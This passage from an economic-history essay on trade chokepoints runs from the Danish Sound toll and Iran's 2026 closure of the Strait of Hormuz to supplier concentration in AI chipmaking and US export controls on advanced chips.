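In the 1630s King Christian IV raised the toll several times to pay for his army and his debts, and within a few years his income from it had more than doubled. The Dutch, who had more ships in the Baltic trade than anyone else, helped Denmark's enemy, Sweden, instead of looking for another route. When Sweden invaded in 1643, Louis de Geer, an arms merchant based in the Dutch Republic, fitted out a fleet for the Swedes. In 1645 the Republic sent warships to escort about 300 merchant ships through the Sound without paying the toll.

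Denmark lost the war that year. It had to exempt Swedish ships from the toll, sign a treaty with the Dutch that fixed lower rates, and give up several provinces. The Swedish exemption lasted until 1720. In 1658 Sweden also took the eastern shore of the Sound, leaving Denmark with guns on only one side.

The toll then lasted another two centuries, partly because the treaty of 1645 stopped the king from raising it as he pleased. A promise of restraint from whoever controls a chokepoint is usually hard to believe, but stronger countries had forced Denmark to make this one and could do so again.

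Those countries also preferred Denmark to Sweden, the likely alternative. In 1658 a Dutch fleet relieved Copenhagen from a Swedish siege, because a strong Sweden in control of both shores would have been a more dangerous toll collector than Denmark, which was weak and held only one.

There was no cheap way round, either. The other two passages into the Baltic, the Great Belt and the Little Belt, were Danish too. Merchants could cart goods overland between Hamburg and Lübeck, but the Danish king came to control much of that land and charged transit dues there. At 1 or 2%, the toll was far less than a bypass would have cost, and far below the 25% that Roman customs officers took on the Red Sea trade.

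Denmark sometimes refused passage through the Sound. During the Anglo-Dutch war of 1652-54, it was allied with the Dutch and closed the strait to English ships. But in most years any captain who paid the toll could pass.

### The Americans stop paying

By the nineteenth century, shipowners objected to the stop at Helsingør as well as the toll. In June 1857, a member of the House of Commons complained that collecting the toll delayed and endangered ships, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates. UK Parliament's *Agreement with Denmark relative to the Sound Dues* records that Britain had settled new terms in August 1841, but Britain kept paying the toll.

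The United States had accepted the toll in a convention of 1826. Under its fifth article, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, American ships would pay no more than those of the most favoured nation. In 1855 President Franklin Pierce gave notice that the United States would end the convention the following year. He held that Denmark had no right to tax passage between two open seas. He refused to buy out the toll because paying would mean admitting that right, but he offered to help pay for lights and buoys.

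American ships provided only about 2% of the toll, judging by what the United States eventually paid, and Denmark could have managed without that money. But other countries also had most-favoured-nation terms, which had reassured users of the strait for generations. If American ships passed free, the other countries could demand the same, and Denmark could lose all its income from the toll.

Denmark called a conference and offered to give up the toll for a single payment. The Copenhagen Convention of 14 March 1857 abolished the toll from 1 April. According to Hansard, the Chancellor of the Exchequer told the Commons just before the signing that the treaty would also give relief from the transit dues. Van Iseghem reported the same to the Belgian parliament in *Traité général et convention particulière concernant l'abolition des péages du Sund*. The parliament also had a separate Belgian convention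 to approve.

| Payer | Payment |
|---|---|
| All countries together | About 33.5 million rigsdaler |
| Britain | 10.1 million rigsdaler (£1.125 million) |
| Russia | 9.7 million rigsdaler |
| United States, by a separate treaty in April 1857 | $393,011 (about 0.7 million rigsdaler) |

The Americans kept to their principle on paper, since their treaty tied the payment to Denmark's upkeep of lights, buoys and pilots.

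The toll had been bringing in about 2.25 million rigsdaler a year, so Denmark received roughly 15 years' income. At 4% interest, a toll certain to last forever would have been worth about 56 million. Denmark accepted 60% of that, the value of a toll with only 23 years left. This depends on the interest rate, but it suggests that Denmark did not expect to collect for much longer. Users saved more than the toll, because their ships no longer had to stop.

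The Spice Route pattern explains very little of the Sound toll's history. Smugglers cheated, but they never threatened the toll. When Denmark raised it in the 1630s, the increase provoked a war rather than a bypass, and Denmark recovered by charging less. Germany later dug a canal from the North Sea to the Baltic, but it opened in 1895, 38 years after passage through the Sound became free.

### Hormuz, February to December 2026

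Before 2026, about 20 million barrels of oil a day left the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, around a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. A fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled into a liquid for shipping, also passed through the strait. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran. Within hours, Iran's Revolutionary Guards were warning ships by radio that none could pass.

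They backed this up with drones, missiles, speedboats and mines, and jammed satellite navigation. They did not have to hit many ships, because insurers withdrew cover from 5 March and most owners will not send out an uninsured tanker. Tanker traffic fell almost to nothing, and Brent crude, the usual benchmark for oil prices, rose from under $100 a barrel to a peak of $126.

From 13 April the United States also controlled traffic through the passage. Its navy stopped ships going to or from Iranian ports, while Iran continued to stop most others. The two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June to end the war and both blockades. The agreement broke down on 8 July after Iran struck more ships, and the United States resumed its blockade six days later.

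#### Passes for friends

Iran kept the strait open to some ships. On 26 March its foreign minister named China, Russia, India, Iraq and Pakistan as countries whose ships could pass, and Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines negotiated similar exceptions. In May Iran set up a Persian Gulf Strait Authority to issue permits, much as Portugal had once issued the cartaz in the same waters. Iran said more than 300 shipping companies had applied by early June.

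It also sold passage. One ship reportedly paid $2 million to use a channel near the Iranian coast. If the ship was a supertanker carrying 2 million barrels, the toll was $1 a barrel, or about 1% of the price of oil at the time, which is no more than Denmark charged.

Iran's toll was so much harder to accept because of the risk to ships, not the price. A captain who paid at Helsingør could be confident of reaching the Baltic, but in April Iranian gunboats fired on an Indian tanker that had clearance to pass, and then seized a container ship, the *Epaminondas*, that had been told it could cross. Washington also threatened to intercept ships that had paid, and warned their owners of sanctions. The toll itself, at a dollar a barrel, was small compared with the cost of shipping Gulf crude to China by supertanker, which the data firm Kpler put at about $37 a barrel in October.

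Closing the strait did not cost Iran money at first, although denying passage normally costs the state that controls a chokepoint. Iran exports oil, and its own tankers could still leave. An analysis by *The New York Times* found that Iran earned more from fuel between the start of the war and 8 May than in the same period a year earlier, while Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates earned less. The United States tried to remove that advantage with its blockade.

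#### How closed is it?

Saudi Arabia had an oil pipeline to the Red Sea, the Emirates had one to Fujairah, outside the strait, and Iraq had one to the Turkish coast. Together the pipelines could carry about 9 million barrels a day, less than half of what the strait had carried. By mid-March the region's exports had dropped from about 25 million barrels a day to 10 million.

Exports recovered faster than visible ship traffic. Tan (2026), in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, reported for Reuters that only a dozen commodity vessels visibly crossed on one September weekend. But producers were also sending out tankers with their transponders off. Abu Dhabi's national oil company carried crude out of the Gulf on shuttle tankers and loaded it onto larger ships in safer water, and the US Navy escorted other tankers along the coast of Oman. In the week to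 18 October, by Kpler's figures, the Middle East exported more than 24 million barrels a day, slightly more than before the war. About 14 million of that came through Hormuz.

Flows have since fallen again. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) gives figures from the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval body that advises shipping. About 138 ships a day crossed before the war, so 6% is about eight. Yet the oil analyst Rory Johnston estimated at the start of December that 10 to 12 million barrels a day were still getting through, at least half the prewar volume. Both figures can be right, because the first excludes ships with their transponders off. Johnston's estimate is the better guide to how much oil Iran is stopping, though nobody can count the hidden tankers exactly.

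EconoTimes reports that the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a research group, recorded 33 strikes on commercial ships in November. In early December, Iran was still attacking ships and the United States was still blockading Iranian oil. Qatari mediators have gone back and forth between the two sides without reaching a settlement.

### Helium and gas for chipmakers

Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers during manufacturing, and for some steps they have no good substitute. About 30% of the world's supply came from Ras Laffan, a gas complex in Qatar. Iranian attacks in March damaged the complex, and a major supplier said it could no longer fulfil its contracts. By early April distributors were rationing deliveries.

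Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*, published that month, cites the credit-rating agency Moody's on helium, which had been in surplus the year before but was now rising sharply in spot price. Reopening the strait would not restore supply at once, because Qatar would still have to repair the plant. Stored helium, recycling and long-term contracts gave chipmakers some time. A Moody's analyst also named Israeli bromine as a risk, but that risk comes from the war rather than the closure, because Israel does not ship bromine through Hormuz.

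Energy prices also rose. On 28 October the main European gas price briefly reached €100 per megawatt-hour, about three times its level before the war. Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the world's chips, import nearly all their gas, and data centres everywhere need electricity.

The evidence that any of this reduced the supply of chips is weak. Prices of some microchip components had risen 17-fold in a year, but two BlackRock portfolio managers quoted by Axios attributed this to booming demand rather than supply. In July the International Monetary Fund judged that spending on AI was offsetting much of the oil shock's damage to the world economy, which suggests that a helium shortage had not yet stopped the chip factories. Helium is a small part of the cost of a chip, so chipmakers can outbid many other users for it. A longer shortage could still hurt them once their stocks run down.

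### Why users build pipelines

Closing a strait gives users a reason to avoid it even if the holder lowers the toll. Suppose a pipeline costs a producer $2 a barrel more than sending oil through a strait, before tolls. If the toll is $1, the pipeline isn't worth building. But suppose the producer also expects the strait to close for one year in every twenty, and would lose $50 on each barrel it couldn't ship. That loss averages $2.50 a barrel over the twenty years, so the pipeline is worth building even if the toll is zero.

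Gulf producers seem to have reached this conclusion. They are pursuing new pipelines with a combined capacity of about 7 million barrels a day, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) findings reported in Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026). Buyers are reacting too. Since February, 25 countries have announced policies to run more of their economies on electricity, and imports of solar panels and batteries into Africa and Asia have risen quickly.

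Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) reports an IEA scenario in which the risk to shipping persists and the need for oil to pass through the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035. The IEA does not call this a forecast, and a lasting peace could make some of the pipelines look like a waste of money. If the scenario proves roughly right, Iran will have lost most of its leverage over oil shipments within ten years of closing the strait, almost exactly as the Spice Route pattern describes. But pipelines take years to build, and Iran needs its hold on the strait for the present war.

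## How AI chipmaking came to depend on a few suppliers

Unlike the Strait of Hormuz, the chokepoints in chipmaking were created by companies, and most are less than forty years old. In the early 1980s, dozens of firms in the United States, Japan and Europe designed chips and made them in their own factories, using lithography machines from several competing suppliers. The trade became concentrated without conquest. Firms dropped out one by one because each new generation of chips cost more to make, and only the leaders sold enough to cover the cost.

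### TSMC and the price of a factory

Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987. Taiwan's government put up about half the money, and the Dutch electronics company Philips put up more than a quarter. Until then, engineers with a design but no factory had to rent spare capacity from a large chipmaker, which made its own chips first and might be a competitor. Chang promised that TSMC would sell no chips of its own. Companies such as Nvidia, which started in 1993, therefore did not need their own factories, and their orders helped pay for TSMC's next factory.

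A factory for the most advanced chips cost roughly $1 billion in the mid-1990s and costs $20 billion or more now. Around 2001, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced processors. IBM stopped making chips in 2015 and paid GlobalFoundries, a foundry company, $1.5 billion to take its factories. Three years later GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips, leaving only TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Intel then lost several years to production problems.

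Suppose TSMC writes off the cost of a $20 billion factory over five years, or $4 billion a year. If the factory processes 600,000 wafers a year (the silicon discs that chips are printed on), that comes to $6,667 a wafer. A newcomer with an equally expensive factory but half the orders has to recover $13,333 a wafer. The newcomer will also spoil more chips. If a wafer has room for 60 large chips, and TSMC gets 42 that work while the newcomer gets 21, the factory cost per working chip is $159 for TSMC and $635 for the newcomer.

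The newcomer can close this gap only by processing more wafers and learning from its mistakes, but customers are reluctant to order wafers from it until the gap has closed. Moving a chip to another foundry also means redoing much of the design, which can take a year or more.

### ASML's long wait

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer, and a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The best machines of the 2000s used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second.

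Japanese researchers printed the first patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the mid-1980s. In 1997 Intel organised a consortium to develop the technology with American government laboratories, and ASML, which Philips and a partner had set up in 1984, joined in 1999. American officials objected to letting in Nikon, one of the Japanese companies that then led the market, so politics helped decide who would later control this chokepoint. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC together bought 23% of ASML and promised €1.38 billion for its research. Chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019.

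A second supplier would have to repeat most of this. ASML gets its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from TRUMPF, two German companies that spent many years on the problem, and it owns nearly a quarter of the Zeiss division that makes the mirrors. A rival would also need a chipmaker willing to put an unproven machine into a factory where a day's stoppage costs millions. The market is also small, as ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2024. If a rival spent €6 billion on development, then sold ten machines a year at a profit of €100 million each, it would need six years of sales to recover that money, after perhaps fifteen years with no sales.

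### Nvidia's chips and CUDA

Nvidia first made graphics processors, which perform many small calculations at once, for computer games. In 2006 it introduced CUDA, software that lets programmers use these processors for other work. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto used two of Nvidia's gaming cards to train a program that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The rest of the field soon bought the same hardware.

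Programs written in CUDA run only on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has added a large library of ready-made routines to CUDA. A competitor with an equally fast chip still has to persuade customers to rewrite and retest code that already works. In 2020 Nvidia also bought Mellanox, whose networking equipment lets thousands of accelerators work together.

This barrier is probably weaker than those around ASML and TSMC. A few very large buyers account for much of the demand, and they can afford engineers to do the rewriting. AI systems that write code are also making the job cheaper.

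### From a design file to a data centre

Nvidia designed Rubin, its newest accelerator, with chip-design software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. TSMC makes Rubin's processors in Taiwan, using ASML's lithography machines and chemicals that come largely from Japan. Each wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over three months or more.

SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. They stack thin memory chips and connect them with wires that run vertically through the silicon. TSMC then mounts eight of these stacks beside two processors on an interposer, a slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Few companies can do this well at such a size. *台积电法说会*, 张's account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, quotes the chairman, C. C. Wei, as saying that TSMC already mass-produces packages five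 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, which he thought no other company could do.

Other companies, most of them Taiwanese, assemble 72 accelerators into a rack about the size of a wardrobe. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave among the first to receive these racks. A shortage at any stage holds up the rest, because a finished processor is useless without its memory.

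### How concentrated is each step?

Akimitsu put the stages on one scale, the HHI, using shares from 2025 where they were available.

| Stage | Leading holder | Share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, nearly all TSMC | 92% | Not given |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, United States | 86% | Not given |
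| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, South Korea | About 57% | 4,174 |
| Design software | Three firms, mostly American | 74% together | 2,030 |

The memory index of 4,174 is the sum of the squares of the three firms' percentage market shares. The leader's 57% contributes 3,249 points. The other two firms share the remaining 43% and must contribute 925 points, as they would if one had 22% (484 points) and the other 21% (441). The market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal firms. Grouping the firms by home country raises the index to about 6,600, because SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, together have nearly four-fifths of the market. This grouping counts Micron as American, although it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

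For packaging, Akimitsu squares TSMC's 90% share and adds nothing for the other 10%, because the source doesn't say who holds it. The resulting index of 8,100 is therefore a minimum, but even a single rival holding the whole 10% would raise it only to 8,200. An error in TSMC's share would matter far more, since a true share of 80% would lower the index to about 6,400.

Such an error is possible. The packaging share is an estimate by the market-research firm TrendForce, the memory share comes from a similar firm, Counterpoint Research, and Nvidia's 86% is an analysts' estimate. The lithography figure is not an estimate, because only one company makes EUV machines, but it depends on treating EUV as a separate market. Nikon and Canon still sell older kinds of lithography machine, and a chipmaker can print fairly advanced chips without EUV by exposing each layer several times, at a higher cost.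 Akimitsu attributes the 92% for Taiwan to a 2021 study, done before TSMC opened its first factory in Arizona, so the present share is probably lower.

#### Losing the machine, or paying double for it

Akimitsu's point that chipmakers have more to fear from losing refined metals than from a higher price also applies to ASML's machines. Suppose an EUV machine costs $200 million and lasts five years, or $40 million a year. If it makes a million exposures a year and each wafer needs twenty, it serves 50,000 wafers a year, at $800 each. If each wafer yields twenty working accelerators, that is $40 per accelerator. Doubling the machine's price would therefore add $40 to the cost of making an accelerator that sells for $30,000, whereas without the machine TSMC couldn't make the accelerator at all.

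Memory, by contrast, is a large part of what an accelerator costs to build. If it makes up 40% of the production cost, and production cost is a quarter of the selling price, memory accounts for $10 of every $100 that Nvidia charges. Doubling the price of memory would cost Nvidia or its customers another $10.

### The memory shortage and who profits

Memory became scarce in 2026. In a lecture that February, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, described the largest American technology companies as struggling to get enough processors and memory chips (Regan, 2026, *Chips and Chokepoints*). High-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. If the makers switch a tenth of their capacity to it, they produce a tenth less ordinary memory and almost 7% fewer gigabytes in total.

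The three makers couldn't respond quickly, since a new memory factory takes two years or more to build. They also had reason to be careful, because price collapses had driven out many of the roughly twenty significant makers of the 1990s, including Germany's Qimonda in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. SK Hynix itself lost 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) in 2023.

Some of the cost falls on people who aren't buying AI chips. Makers of phones and ordinary computers need memory too, and they have to compete with AI companies for the output of the same three firms.

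A shortage lets suppliers charge more than they need to cover their costs, and economists call the excess a scarcity rent. Gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, is a rough guide to who receives this rent, but it overstates the amount because companies must also pay for research out of that money. The following results are for the third quarter of 2026, except Nvidia's, which are for its quarter ending 25 October.

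| Company | Revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | $87 billion |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | 66.4% | $31 billion |
| ASML | €11.7 billion | 57.5% | €6.7 billion |

The figures come from NVIDIA's results, 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026), and Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026).

ASML has the tightest hold on its market but the lowest margin of the three. It buys many expensive parts from suppliers who add their own margins, and it sells EUV machines to only about five customers, three of whom helped pay to develop them. TSMC could probably charge Nvidia more, but higher prices would send customers to Samsung and Intel. Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. TSMC is like the holder of a strait who charges 10 when merchants would pay 30.

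Together these companies earn far more than the earlier toll examples would suggest. In those examples, several holders set their tolls separately, and each drives away traffic that the others would have charged. But the examples assume that the holders can carry all the traffic buyers will pay for. With the demand curve used earlier, P = 100 − Q, three holders on one route would carry 25 loads. If they can carry only 20, buyers will pay 80 a load, and a holder who raises his toll takes money from the other two instead of losing customers.

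AI chipmaking has been in this position, though it may not last. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Together, the increases would add 69%, but Nordqvist reports that ASML still expects to fall short of demand in both years. Wei could not tell whether TSMC's shortfall would grow or shrink.

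Nvidia orders far ahead to keep its priority with suppliers. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times its revenue for the quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Rivals may find the best factories already full, but if demand fell, Nvidia would still owe much of that money. It also expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72% in the next quarter. More expensive memory could be one reason, though switching to a new product often lowers margins too.

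### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Nvidia's margin gives its largest customers a strong incentive to design their own accelerators. Suppose Nvidia charges $40,000 for a chip that costs $10,000 to make. A cloud company can also have its own chip made for $10,000, but needs three of them to do the work of two Nvidia chips. It therefore pays $15,000 to replace each Nvidia chip and saves $25,000. If the design costs $2 billion, the company recovers that after replacing 80,000 Nvidia chips. If Nvidia cut its price to $20,000, the saving would be only $5,000 per chip and the company would have to replace 400,000.

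Google has used its own accelerators, called TPUs, since 2015 and has trained its Gemini models on them. In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to use up to a million TPUs. By then Amazon had built a cluster of about 500,000 of its Trainium chips for Anthropic. These chips are serious alternatives to Nvidia's, and their development largely fits the Spice Route pattern.

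Google's and Amazon's chips still depend on TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's, and on the three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. If Google's TPUs took half of Nvidia's market, the accelerator stage would be much less concentrated, but Taiwan would matter just as much. Google also still buys from Nvidia. The largest cloud and internet companies spent $60.1 billion on Nvidia's data-centre products in one quarter, probably because their customers want CUDA and because no one can get enough chips of any kind.

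### Could an army seize the factories?

No company or country owns the whole AI chip trade the way the Dutch East India Company owned the nutmeg trade, from the groves to the warehouse in Amsterdam. TSMC can't make advanced chips without ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and ASML would have very few customers for those machines without TSMC. Miller said in a lecture that no country can make even a moderately advanced chip by itself, not even the United States, which has the largest overall share of the industry.

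Any one holder can therefore stop production but needs the others to continue it. This limits what anyone could gain by force. On Banda, the Dutch needed only the nutmeg trees and people who knew how to tend them. An army that captured TSMC's factories would need spare parts, chemicals, software and service engineers from countries that would probably have cut it off.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that TSMC's dependence on imports helps to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They call this the "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. They think a self-sufficient TSMC would invite attack, since China could seize the factories and operate them, as Japan seized the oil fields of South-East Asia in the Second World War. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made a similar point when he said that "nobody can control TSMC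 by force". ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the EUV machines remotely. The more common argument, the "silicon shield", is that both China and the United States have too much to lose if TSMC stops working.

The factories would still have some value to an invader. About a fifth of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from older types of chip, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. Chinese companies have long experience of running the machines that make such chips, and Taiwan's engineers would be valuable even if the newest production lines never ran again.

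China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than TSMC. If an invasion stopped the factories, a Chinese government that wanted the island for political reasons would lose one possible benefit of invading but would still have its main reason. The supply chain would deter that government only if disrupting it made war more harmful to China, which depends on how much China still gets from it. North American customers provide 79% of TSMC's revenue, and American export controls already keep many of the best chips from Chinese buyers, so the loss of TSMC could hurt the United States more than China. Some Chinese leaders might even count that as a gain in a long rivalry.

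Pham and Scholten accept part of this. They argue that export controls push China to replace foreign suppliers, which makes a later war less damaging to China, and that the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan if it made its own chips. They recommend narrow controls with clear conditions for lifting them. Their argument depends on the risk of war being spread fairly evenly over the coming years. They acknowledge that someone who thinks the danger is greatest in the next few years would have more reason to favour strict controls now.

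A blockade would be harder to deter than an invasion, because China could stop Taiwan's exports without having to run a factory. Pham and Scholten reply that other countries would still have strong reasons to retaliate against China's chip industry, and that they should announce in advance what would lead them to do so. But those countries would also be losing their own supply of chips, so they might prefer to settle.

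The evidence on whether the chip supply chain deters an invasion of Taiwan is inconclusive. Pham and Scholten cite their own study, which found that trade in goods that are hard to replace makes armed conflict less likely. But manufacturers have used EUV for only about seven years, and American forces and the difficulty of landing an army on Taiwan could explain the peace just as well. The supply chain makes the factories a poor reason to invade, but it is much less certain to stop a government that has other reasons.

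### Factories outside Taiwan

Besides war, Miller mentioned a devastating earthquake as a danger to the factories in Taiwan. Building elsewhere would protect customers against both. The United States set aside more than $50 billion for domestic chipmaking under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel are all building factories there.

According to 张, TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona. In October 2026 it was installing equipment in its second factory there and expected to begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. It was also looking at sites in Texas. But over the next few years it plans to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and only five or six abroad. The overseas factories cost more to run, and TSMC expects them to reduce its margins for years.

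Packaging has to move as well, because a processor made in Arizona is still exposed to a blockade if it goes back to Taiwan to be joined to its memory. In October TSMC ordered $2 billion worth of interposers from GlobalFoundries, which will make them in the United States. The order brings GlobalFoundries into the AI supply chain eight years after it stopped competing with TSMC on the most advanced chips.

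The new factories spread production among countries much more than among companies. Suppose TSMC made all the world's leading-edge chips and moved 30% of production from Taiwan to the United States. The HHI by country would fall from 10,000 to 5,800, but the HHI by company would stay at 10,000. An earthquake would do less damage, and American officials would have more power over TSMC, but Nvidia would still have only one foundry to buy from.

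Samsung and Intel are the most likely second suppliers. In 2025 Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for the carmaker Tesla at its new factory in Texas. Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX have since started a chipmaking project called Terafab, and TSMC has discussed using some of Terafab's capacity. Wei told analysts that several arrangements were possible, but that TSMC would have to run the factory.

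## US export licences as a means of control, 2018-2026

TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan and on Dutch lithography machines, but the United States decides who may buy many of them. It can do this because American companies supply most chip-design software and many of the machines that coat, etch and inspect wafers. The United States claims authority over products made with this technology anywhere in the world. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants or refuses export licences.

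### ASML and Huawei, 2018-20

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to export an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese chipmaker, and American officials looked for a way to block the sale. US export rules covered a foreign-made machine only if American parts made up more than a quarter of its value, and ASML's fell short of that. The officials lobbied the Dutch instead, and in July 2019 gave the prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence report on what could follow if China acquired the technology. The Dutch then let the licence lapse, and ASML never delivered the machine.

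The Chinese telecoms company Huawei was harder to cut off. In May 2019 BIS put it on the Entity List, which meant nobody could send it American goods without a licence. But Huawei designed its own phone chips and had TSMC make them. According to a note on the legal website JD Supra, Huawei kept ordering chips from foreign foundries that used American software and technology.

BIS closed this route on 15 May 2020 with a rule that applied only to Huawei. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Creates a Special "Direct Product" Rule for Huawei*, foundries had 120 days to finish chips already in production. In August BIS widened the rule to stop Huawei from buying similar chips designed by other companies. TSMC gave up a customer that had provided about a seventh of its revenue, and Huawei's own revenue fell by 29% in 2021.

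### Following one chip out of Taiwan

BIS had expanded the foreign direct product rule to reach Huawei's suppliers. The rule puts some goods made abroad with American technology under American export controls. It dates from 1959, but for sixty years BIS used it mainly for military and satellite equipment.

Suppose a Swiss company designs an AI accelerator, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a company in Shanghai orders a thousand. No American designs, makes, sells or ships the chips. The advanced-chip part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) still covers the order, in four steps.

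1. **The tools.** The chip qualifies if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology. It also qualifies if it comes from a factory in which any "major component" is such a product. That means any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one inspection machine built to an American design is enough.

2. **The chip.** It must be on a list of advanced chips and the computers that contain them. A processor for a washing machine drops out at this step, even if it comes from the same factory.

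3. **The destination.** In the 2024 text, the seller had to know that the chip was going to China or another listed country, or to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS later extended this step to every destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a new rule in November kept the worldwide scope.

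4. **The licence.** The first three steps only bring the chip under American rules. The seller then has to check whether this particular sale needs a licence. A sale to a German carmaker doesn't. The sale to Shanghai does, and BIS would normally refuse it.

The United States can enforce the rule without stationing officers at TSMC. If TSMC ignored the rule, BIS could fine it or cut it off from American machines, spare parts and software. TSMC also depends on North American customers for most of its revenue. Enforcement this way costs far less than the fleet that Portugal sent to the Red Sea every season, but it works only as long as foundries can't do without American equipment. When the Huawei rule came out, the law firm Skadden (2020) warned that it might eventually lead foreign chipmakers to look for equipment elsewhere.

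### Limits for a whole country, 2022-23

On 7 October 2022 BIS extended this method to China as a whole. The stated reason was that China could use advanced chips for weapons and military supercomputers. The new controls covered chips and the machines for making them. They also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping with advanced chipmaking in China (BakerHostetler, 2022).

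BIS had to define "advanced" chips numerically. It calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 4,992. The 2022 limits applied to chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the A100's link to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processor unchanged, and sold the chip in China as the A800.

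In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed from the test. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that buyers couldn't get round the rule by combining many small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP is just under 2,400, the threshold at which a chip of its density would have needed a licence.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
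|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Stopped in October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025, under licence from August 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Under licence, case by case, from January 2026 |

When export rules publish a technical limit, engineers can design products to stay within it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes Chinese companies doing this, and notes that slow rule-making gave them time to stockpile. The Bureau of Industry and Security could have prevented companies from designing to the limit by writing vaguer rules, but then companies would not have known which sales were legal.

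Under the 2023 revision, a company headquartered in China also needed a licence for advanced chips at a data centre in another country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says this requirement remained in force in 2026.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licence requirements for advanced chips to most of the world. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through other countries, and to keep large AI data centres in places the United States trusted. BIS issued it under the 2018 act, as it had the earlier controls.

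The rule put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips without a licence. BIS would normally refuse licences for exports to China, Russia and North Korea. Most other countries, including friendly ones such as Poland, Switzerland and India, had a ceiling on their total computing power, though particular data centres could get approval in advance. Controlling every route is the surest way to stop buyers from getting around a chokepoint, but it also gives countries that had no dispute with the holder a reason to look for another supplier.

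Companies and allies protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, President Donald Trump's administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked Congress's auditor to decide whether the announcement itself legally counted as a rule. The original rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it in a new rule that also restricted remote access and required licences for sales to five more countries.

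### Fifteen per cent of the H20

The Trump administration had meanwhile tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 there, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result. The H20 is slower at arithmetic than Nvidia's H100 but moves data in and out of memory faster, which helps when a trained AI model is answering users.

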